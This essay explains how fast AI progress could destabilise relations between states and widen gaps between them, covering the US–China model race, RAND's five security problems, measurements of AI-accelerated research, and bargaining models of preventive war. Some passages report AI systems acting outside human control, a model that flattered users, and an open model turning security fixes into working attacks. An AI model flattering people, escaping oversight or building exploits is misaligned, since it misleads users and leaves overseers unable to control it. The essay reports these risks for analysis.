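# Rapid AI Progress as a Source of Volatility and Inequality Between States

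## What do volatility and inequality between states mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would require thought from a person, such as writing, programming or planning. It has improved very fast since the early 2020s, and the United States and China now treat it as a central field of their rivalry. Many analysts and officials expect this to harm relations between states by making the balance of power less stable (volatility) and by widening the gap between the strongest states and the rest (inequality). People often make these two claims together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

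Volatility means how fast and how unpredictably the relative power of states changes, and how likely those changes are to cause crises or war. It is close to what specialists call instability. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses "instability" for conflict between states, though its editors add that AI might also disrupt economies and institutions without any conflict. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) Inequality between states means the gap between them in wealth, military strength and access to AI, as distinct from inequality among people within a state.

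Power can shift quickly between states that remain nearly equal. If two states of similar strength overtake each other every few months, the gap between them stays small, but neither government knows where it will stand next year. By one count, American and Chinese AI models have followed this pattern, although a lead in models is a long way from a lead in national power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the two countries' best models had almost disappeared, and Business Today (2026) quoted its finding that their models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". In February 2025 a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American one. In March 2026 the top model from the American company Anthropic was 2.7% ahead.

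A stable order can be very unequal. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, cites American spending on military research of about $78.1 billion in 2016. That was more than seven times the total for all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Most of those countries are American allies, and the gap has not brought them close to war with the United States.

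Volatility and inequality sometimes arise together. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude at sea. Its makers built it for trade, but it also let European navies reach countries that had until then been safe from them. This both shifted the balance of power and widened the gap between states.

### The basic terms

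A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the company that trained the model keeps it on machines it controls, sells access over the internet, and can withdraw that access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and the developer cannot take it back.

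A state that downloads a free AI model still needs chips to run it. Training and running models both take computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest of 2010. Since late 2024, developers have also obtained better answers to hard problems by letting models reason for longer before they respond, which uses more compute. A state with more chips can therefore get more out of the same model.

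Governments can limit that supply with export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. It has also tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms, as Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

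The word diffusion covers both the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others and its adoption throughout an economy or an army. A state can have a technology without using it well. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on adoption. He compared an army that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

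Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller applies to AI the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial means making an attack look likely to fail, for instance by hiding or hardening data centres. Punishment means threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Among nuclear powers, punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked, which is easy after a missile strike but can be very hard after sabotage or a cyberattack. This is one reason Mueller doubts that threats alone would protect AI facilities.

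In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state wants a conflict. A government might build a large data centre to run hospitals and guard its power grid against hackers, and a neighbour might think it is for designing weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain why AI makes such misreadings likely. Nuclear programmes have facilities that outsiders can observe and that serve few other purposes, whereas civilian and military uses of AI often function in the same way. A state could therefore prove its good intentions only by revealing its military and economic secrets.

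A state that fears what a rival will soon be able to do can also launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger and comes before the rival poses an immediate threat. This is partly because a rising state cannot easily make a credible promise not to exploit its strength later, which scholars call a commitment problem.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies build the most capable AI models. On an index by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests of capability, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average. In late November 2026, the top public model on the firm Artificial Analysis's index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and models from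 OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the best open-weight model from any country. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Most other states build nothing close to this level and buy access to American models or download Chinese ones. Some middle powers, meaning states with substantial resources other than the United States and China, have their own developers. France has Mistral AI, whose Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when OpenAI's o3, a month older, scored about 147.

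The size of the Chinese lag depends on who measures it and how. Stanford's report found almost no gap in the spring of 2026. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models only 3% behind on a single benchmark, LiveBench. Those figures compare test scores, and a difference of a few points near the top of a test can hide a large difference in ability. Counting the months since the leaders reached the followers' current score gives a steadier measure. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average from January to May 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

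The lag is also longer on tests that are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The evidence better supports a gap of several months, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown one. Qian worries that Americans still talk as if China were about to win, because they count its electricity, engineers and stated ambitions as capabilities.

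Comparing states by their frontier models may also be misleading. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. A government that needs a decent model at a low price may care little about who has the best. But relying on someone else's models or chips carries its own risks, which have made governments concerned about domestic AI capacity, meaning the chips, data centres, models, skilled people and energy for AI that a state controls itself. Sovereign AI is the policy aim of developing, running or controlling AI without needing permission from a foreign state or company.

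### Three ways AI may affect relations between states

The OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues distinguishes three ways rapid AI progress could matter for states, through its effect on their ability to use and deter force, the resources behind national power, and their ability to understand what rivals are doing.

On force and deterrence, the paper focuses more on science than on battlefield robots. A few discoveries have often shifted military balances, and the question is how much AI will speed up discovery. Ballistic-missile submarines, for example, protect a country's ability to retaliate because they are hard to find. AI might help researchers find better materials for magnetic sensors, which could make the submarines easier to detect. Denser batteries for drones or a break in encryption could also shift military balances.

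The pathway through resources depends on whether compute, like oil or steel, will become something powerful states must have. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Nobody knows, and much depends on what the important capabilities will cost. If they need far more compute than anyone has yet paid for, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. Other countries might then fall so far behind that their armies no longer mattered, which would widen inequality between states. If the capabilities are cheap, small groups could acquire the means to do serious damage, which would add to volatility. A fall in price could therefore reduce inequality while increasing volatility.

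Understanding a rival mostly means learning its secrets. AI may be able to uncover these without espionage, by inferring a cabinet's private decisions from its members' public behaviour or rediscovering a weapon designer's trick from physics alone. It may also help states keep secrets, since outsiders can see little of the research done inside a data centre. The effect could be to raise or lower volatility. Arms control has long relied on mutual visibility to calm fears, but a state that sees its rival's weak points clearly may grow confident that it could win a war.

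Pruet and colleagues based the three pathways partly on interviews with senior figures in US national security, along with some economists and scientists. The interviewees include the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, two former deputy national security advisers and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Pruet and colleagues write, "No one we spoke with expressed confidence they can predict this future." That candour is welcome in a paper from a company that sells the technology. But everyone thanked in the paper for an interview has made a career at American institutions, and people in Beijing or Nairobi might have different worries. The three pathways are best read as places to look for evidence.

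### Five problems of national security

A list from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, is more openly about danger. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd drew it up in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). All five problems concern AGI, which Mitre said was plausible, though its timing was uncertain.

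1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to reply in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change what national power rests on, to the benefit of the states that adopt it best.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might guide people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act on its own in the world, outside human control.
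5. Instability: the race to build AGI might itself push rivals into arms build-ups or a first strike.

Instability and wonder weapons are problems of volatility. Mitre stresses that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do, so a race could end in war even if no wonder weapon ever appeared. A wonder weapon that one state kept to itself would also create a wide gap between states, but the immediate danger is its suddenness. Systemic shifts mainly affect inequality. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, where adopting a new technology has tended to matter more than inventing it. Adoption can change the ranking of states over many years without a crisis.

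Empowered nonexperts and artificial entities do not fit well under either heading, because the threat comes from something other than a state. They could still add to volatility, since a government might blame a rival for an attack that a handful of criminals or a runaway program carried out.

Mitre has also warned that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk. Open-weight models might have this effect. They give poorer states capable AI that no foreign company can switch off, but they are also available to everyone else. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

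## Why would the speed of AI progress matter?

Governments have usually had, and needed, years to get used to a new weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union had no hotline between their leaders until after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, seventeen years after the first atomic bombs. Their first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972. The two countries had several close calls along the way, and Pruet and colleagues think they got through them partly by luck.

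Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it already does among AI companies. Budgets, military doctrine and treaties change more slowly. An arms treaty limits things that negotiators can define in advance, such as missiles and warheads, so after an unexpected discovery it may limit the wrong things. States also find it harder to reach a peaceful settlement when power shifts suddenly than when it shifts slowly.

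### A century of science in ten years

Weapons programmes are the clearest case because they run for so long. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a hundred years of progress, so navies in 2040 would have sensors that they would otherwise expect around 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. They calculate that before the last submarine first deploys, the science would be fifty years beyond where the navy expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. This implies that the submarine would retire around 2080.

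The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speedup. The designers of a submarine that retires in 2080 have to allow for fifty years of progress in sensors after 2030. At ten times the old rate, that progress would arrive by 2035, before the fleet was complete. At twice the old rate it would arrive in 2055, and at 1.3 times in about 2068. Even a doubling would therefore use up the designers' allowance 25 years early, but the navy would still have time to respond.

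The example also assumes that faster research would bring new equipment into service sooner. A new sensor needs trials at sea, factories to make it and ships or aircraft to carry it, and AI may not speed these up nearly as much as research. Submarines may also remain hard to find no matter how much progress is made.

### How fast is AI improving?

The best evidence on research speed-ups is about AI research itself, and nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up in a military science. The concern in AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this happened with little human help, progress could become much faster than anything governments have planned for.

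The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

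The main measurement of faster AI progress comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. But the result depends on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

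METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

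Output figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic has reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

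METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. The estimate could instead be too low if AI takes over more of the research. The most serious problem for outsiders is that METR had to let Anthropic redact the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

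By contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of the company's research as a whole. According to a Russian news article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people had to correct or contribute to about 88% of changes. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. The new model solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

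DeepMind relied partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, which is weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for drawing conclusions about risk from a survey, partly because the sample was so small. DeepMind's other measure, an index of 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later rate is still about 1.3 times the earlier one, and 1.3 is the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The two companies' results are therefore closer than "twice as fast" and "no significant speed-up" suggest.

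Google's leaders have made bolder claims than those in its report. In October its co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind's research may have sped up since the report, but the report at least gives numbers, while these remarks come from people promoting a product.

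AI progress can also speed up without AI improving itself, for example when human developers introduce a new method. Epoch AI found that models that reason before they answer have improved two to three times as fast as models that do not on three measures of capability, but a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers changed several things at once when they introduced reasoning models, including how they trained them and how much compute the models used to answer.

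The evidence supports roughly a doubling at one leading company and a smaller change, or none, at another, both far short of tenfold. The increase could still grow, since METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though it was not confident. For an October report, the firm Gladstone AI surveyed specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months.

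### The slow part is adoption

Even if AI models improve very fast, the world might change slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that people and organisations limit the speed of adoption, which is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. A company can release a better model every month, but a hospital has to test a model, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before using it.

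Pruet and colleagues note that factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for a central source of mechanical power. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Pruet and colleagues think organisations may be making similarly poor use of AI today. If so, doubling the pace of model improvement would not double the pace of the changes that a foreign military would notice.

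This argument is strong for economies but less reassuring about security. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and some dangerous uses need very little adoption. An intelligence agency can use a newly discovered software flaw without reorganising itself, and no army had to adopt the Chinese model for it to turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. Slow institutions can even make security worse, because the defenders are institutions too. The navy in the submarine example is in trouble because it cannot change its fleet as fast as someone else can improve a sensor.

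### Kreps and Brundage on the race

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a quick transition to AGI that rivals can watch would be safer than a slow, secretive one. For her, the dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they will do with it. She compares this "pre-AGI zone" to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty helped to produce one nuclear crisis after another. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles were, because it is hidden in code, data and private computers. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a terrible mistake.

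Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. Governments could use it to forecast how a blockade would affect politics inside the target country, or whether a move by a proxy force would cause escalation. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. Instead, states and companies would run their own systems but test them in similar ways, so that rivals had roughly the same picture of which actions were dangerous. She accepts that the systems could make errors and that leaders might trust them too much. Another problem is that a government that can forecast its rival's reactions well might use the forecasts to work out how far it can push that rival.

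Brundage thinks the speed of the race makes it dangerous. AI is hard to make safe and being first brings rewards, so competitors will skip precautions. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each said in a policy that it might relax its safeguards if others did. In 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of this, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would also have been fixing more faults before release, and they were not. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much.

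Brundage fears that the same habits will cause international crises once armies depend on AI. One possibility is a "flash war", named after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on each side react to each other so quickly that serious harm occurs before any leader understands what is happening. Another is an attack by a state that thinks it has only weeks to act before a rival's AI cancels out its own nuclear deterrent. He also expects fast progress to raise the risk of catastrophic terrorist attacks and of accidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

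Much of this disagreement comes from different timetables. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so faster progress could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. Brundage predicted in 2025 that, by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, the uncertain period is already short, so faster progress would shorten it by months at most and leave even less time for safety work.

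Neither timetable looks quite right at the end of 2026. Brundage also expected AI to be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but nine months later DeepMind's engineers were still correcting most of its code changes. Yet a wait of 15 to 30 years is hard to reconcile with a company making two years of progress in one, largely with AI's help. The real figure is probably closer to Brundage's, which would make the case for going faster much weaker.

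Brundage's flash war scenario assumes that armies will hand fast decisions to machines because falling behind would be too dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor's account of cautious adoption also holds for armies, this danger is further off than the others. A frightened government could attack because of what it believes its rival is about to build, even if neither army has handed decisions to machines.

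### What rivals can see

Kreps's argument also depends on what she calls a moderate level of transparency. Companies can keep their methods and training data secret, but governments and competing companies must be able to follow progress through published test results, the amount of compute in use and other signals. Without this transparency, they would be racing faster without knowing how far ahead or behind they were.

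The METR assessment is a good test, and the result is mixed. Anthropic let outsiders study its unreleased models and publish their conclusion about the company's speed, which is roughly what Kreps has in mind, but it kept the causes secret. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the causes were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable worry, and Kreps's version of transparency allows for it.

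But Anthropic's own account was less informative. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible in a private version of the same report. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

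A foreign government with only public information would have done worse. The acceleration is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Watching data centres would not have helped much either, though Kreps and Brundage both hope that outsiders can track AI by tracking compute. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, so an observer who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic was using for training could still have missed that its pace of progress had doubled.

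Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, but thezvi complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* of often having no way to tell what the scores meant. The US government has a voluntary process for examining models before release, and Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that leading companies had signed a voluntary White House accord promising stronger internal controls and monitoring. Washington may learn from these arrangements what American companies have, but officials in Beijing learn little from them and might also misjudge the race.

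Chinese developers are easier to examine in one respect, because their best public models are open-weight and American researchers can download and test them. But this reveals nothing about what the companies keep private. The transparency that Kreps assumes exists in part, and mostly because companies choose to provide it. They can withdraw it, and competition gives them a reason to, which lends some support to Brundage's view.

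### Would slowing down help?

Many people in the AI industry want a slower pace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

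In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay targets the feedback that METR thinks is behind most of Anthropic's acceleration. Amodei does not want a general pause.

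David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry had bent regulation to its own benefit, which often involves making it harder for new companies to compete. Suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and a challenger would need the government's permission to catch up by risky means. But the rules would also restrict Anthropic, and the waiting period would most hurt whichever company was gaining most from using AI in research. The charge is a reason to look closely at who would write the tests and grant permission, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

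China is a harder problem for the plan, because a 90-day wait is about as long as the whole American lead by Raschka's count. The lead would shrink by less than 90 days, since research could continue during the wait, and Epoch AI's longer average lag of seven months would leave more room. Even so, an American law that China did not match would narrow the gap a little each time it applied, and politicians who already fear losing the race would want to repeal it. Kreps thinks a slowdown would also lengthen the uncertain period, which would be worst if neither side could tell whether the other had slowed down.

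An agreement would therefore need verification. Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, audits to check compliance, and incentives to take part. He wants inspectors to start with compute, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. A limit on compute would slow research, since experiments need chips. But it would be a poor way to check a promise not to use AI in research, because a laboratory could break the promise using the same chips it uses for other work. Evaluators inside laboratories could see more, as METR did, and they are the part of Amodei's plan that should appeal to both Kreps and Brundage. However, neither China nor the United States seems likely to admit the other's evaluators soon.

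Britain is trying to start with something easier. In a speech on 30 November, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but would not include a speed limit. Its provisions on disclosure and checks could still reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so even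 Britain may have no binding rules of its own until the negotiations finish.

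## Could a shift in power caused by AI lead to war?

War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that could foresee how a war would end could agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the losses from fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 from the fighting whether or not it won. Each can expect 40 from war (50 minus 10), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops states from finding such a bargain. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who make others bear the harm of war, and looked for reasons that would apply even to rational governments acting for their countries.

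He found two that convinced him. The first is private information. Governments know things about their own strength that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. These estimates could not both be right, because the two chances of victory added up to more than one. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked. AI could make this problem worse, because a state that has used AI to find a way into a rival's air-defence network cannot prove it without showing the rival what to repair.

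Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer concessions now and promise more later. But the declining state knows that nobody can hold the rising state to that promise once it is strong. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

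Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In 1939, British leaders became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as they grew more certain of what it was. If private information were the only cause of war, learning more about a rival would make a state less likely to fight. Powell found that a large, rapid shift in power underlies several kinds of commitment problem. One is the temptation to strike first, because a state that holds back shifts power to its rival by letting it strike first instead.

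### A condition for war

A simple model gives how large and rapid a shift must be to cause war. Each year, two states divide benefits worth 1. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability p and then keeps all the benefits from now on. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to p − d. The number δ measures how much the states care about the future. If δ = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit today, and the benefits from all future years together are worth W = δ/(1 − δ) = 9. War reduces each side's total benefits by a one-time amount c.

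Fighting now is worth p(1 + W) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most everything there is to divide this year, which is 1. From next year the rising state will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting. Seen from today, that is worth (p − d)W − δc. The declining state therefore prefers war now if

W × d > (1 − p) + (1 − δ)c.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. On the right, 1 − p is the most the rising state can offer this year beyond what the declining state could expect from war, and (1 − δ)c is the saving from delaying the cost of a war.

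This example uses p = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and, for simplicity, c = 0. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.4 in a single year, it loses 3.6 by waiting, and the rising state can add only 0.5 to its share that year, so there is war. To prevent war, the rising state would have to hand over more than four times the total benefits available that year. If the same fall takes ten years, the declining state loses 0.36 by waiting a year, which is less than 0.5, so the states can settle. The rising state would hand over 86% of the benefits in the first year and slightly less in each later year of the decline. It would accept this because it expects to take most of the benefits afterward.

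At c = 0, the condition is the same as Powell's. In his account, war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting. The conditions differ when c is above 0, because Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps the savings from peace. The right side of his condition is then (1 − p) + (1 + δ)c, which is harder to exceed. If each state loses the equivalent of a year's benefits by going to war, the right side is 0.6 in the first version and 2.4 in Powell's, and the sudden fall still leads to war in both. If each loses twice as much, Powell's figure rises to 4.3 and the states settle, but in the first version they still fight. The outcome can therefore depend on which state has more bargaining power.

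A gradual decline can also lead to war. At δ = 0.95, W is 19, and the slow fall gives 0.76, which is above 0.5. Governments that care more about the distant future are more willing to fight, because they have more to lose from a permanent decline. The destruction that war brings restrains them. By Powell's formula for very patient states, a sudden fall of 0.4 is sure to cause war only if fighting would destroy less than about 29% of the benefits in dispute. For the slow fall of 0.04 a year, the figure is about 4%.

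### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both governments know exactly how far power will shift and when, which nobody knows about AI. It also assumes that war settles everything permanently, although real wars often end in a partial victory that leaves the loser able to recover. The model omits allies, sabotage and other actions short of war. It also omits nuclear retaliation, which Fearon argued in 2025 would still be possible after AGI arrives.

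The model also treats each state as a single actor. Powell shows separately that if victory would help a government stay in office, it may choose war over a settlement that would suit its country. This could matter for AI if a leader had staked their career on winning the AI race.

The amount to divide is also assumed to be fixed, but AI might make it grow. Growth could make war more attractive by raising the value of whatever share a state expects to lose, or less attractive because a war that destroyed chip factories and data centres might also destroy much of the future wealth.

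Finally, Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who point out that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from a decision to build weapons rather than simply happening. If a rival can see that decision, the threat of attack may deter it. If the rival cannot see it, a state may try to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

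### When states attacked rising rivals

Past decisions roughly fit the model. German leaders accepted the risk of war in the summer of 1914 partly because they feared that Russia's army expansion, due for completion in 1917, would soon make a war unwinnable. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had reserves for about two years and could see a much larger American fleet under construction. Its leaders knew that their chances in a long war were poor, but they expected those chances to get worse every month. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq could use it to help make a bomb. The attack carried little risk for Israel because Iraq could do little in return.

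States have also let rivals rise. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman refused. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and early on the United States had few bombs. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about acting together. They decided against it, partly because State Department analysts thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, but Britain had decades to adjust and settled a series of disputes with Washington peacefully.

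In the model's terms, Britain faced a slow shift, American officials in 1964 expected a small one, and Truman would have faced a very destructive war. But Japan expected a large shift within a couple of years. These cases illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it, because it is easy to decide after a war that the shift was large. Decisions not to attack also leave less evidence, so historians are probably less likely to know about them.

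Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and Iraq went on to run a larger and more secret programme. An attack on an AI laboratory might likewise lead a country to continue its research in secret. The oil embargo on Japan is an awkward precedent for export controls on chips, because controls meant to slow a rival's rise can also convince it that its position will only get worse. But China can make some chips of its own, which Japan could not do with oil, and a shortage of chips would not ground China's air force. Chip controls therefore put much less pressure on China to go to war than the embargo put on Japan, though they still add some.

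### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

Whether AI would produce the fast or the slow version of the model depends on how its benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues imagine one state that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The lagging state can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

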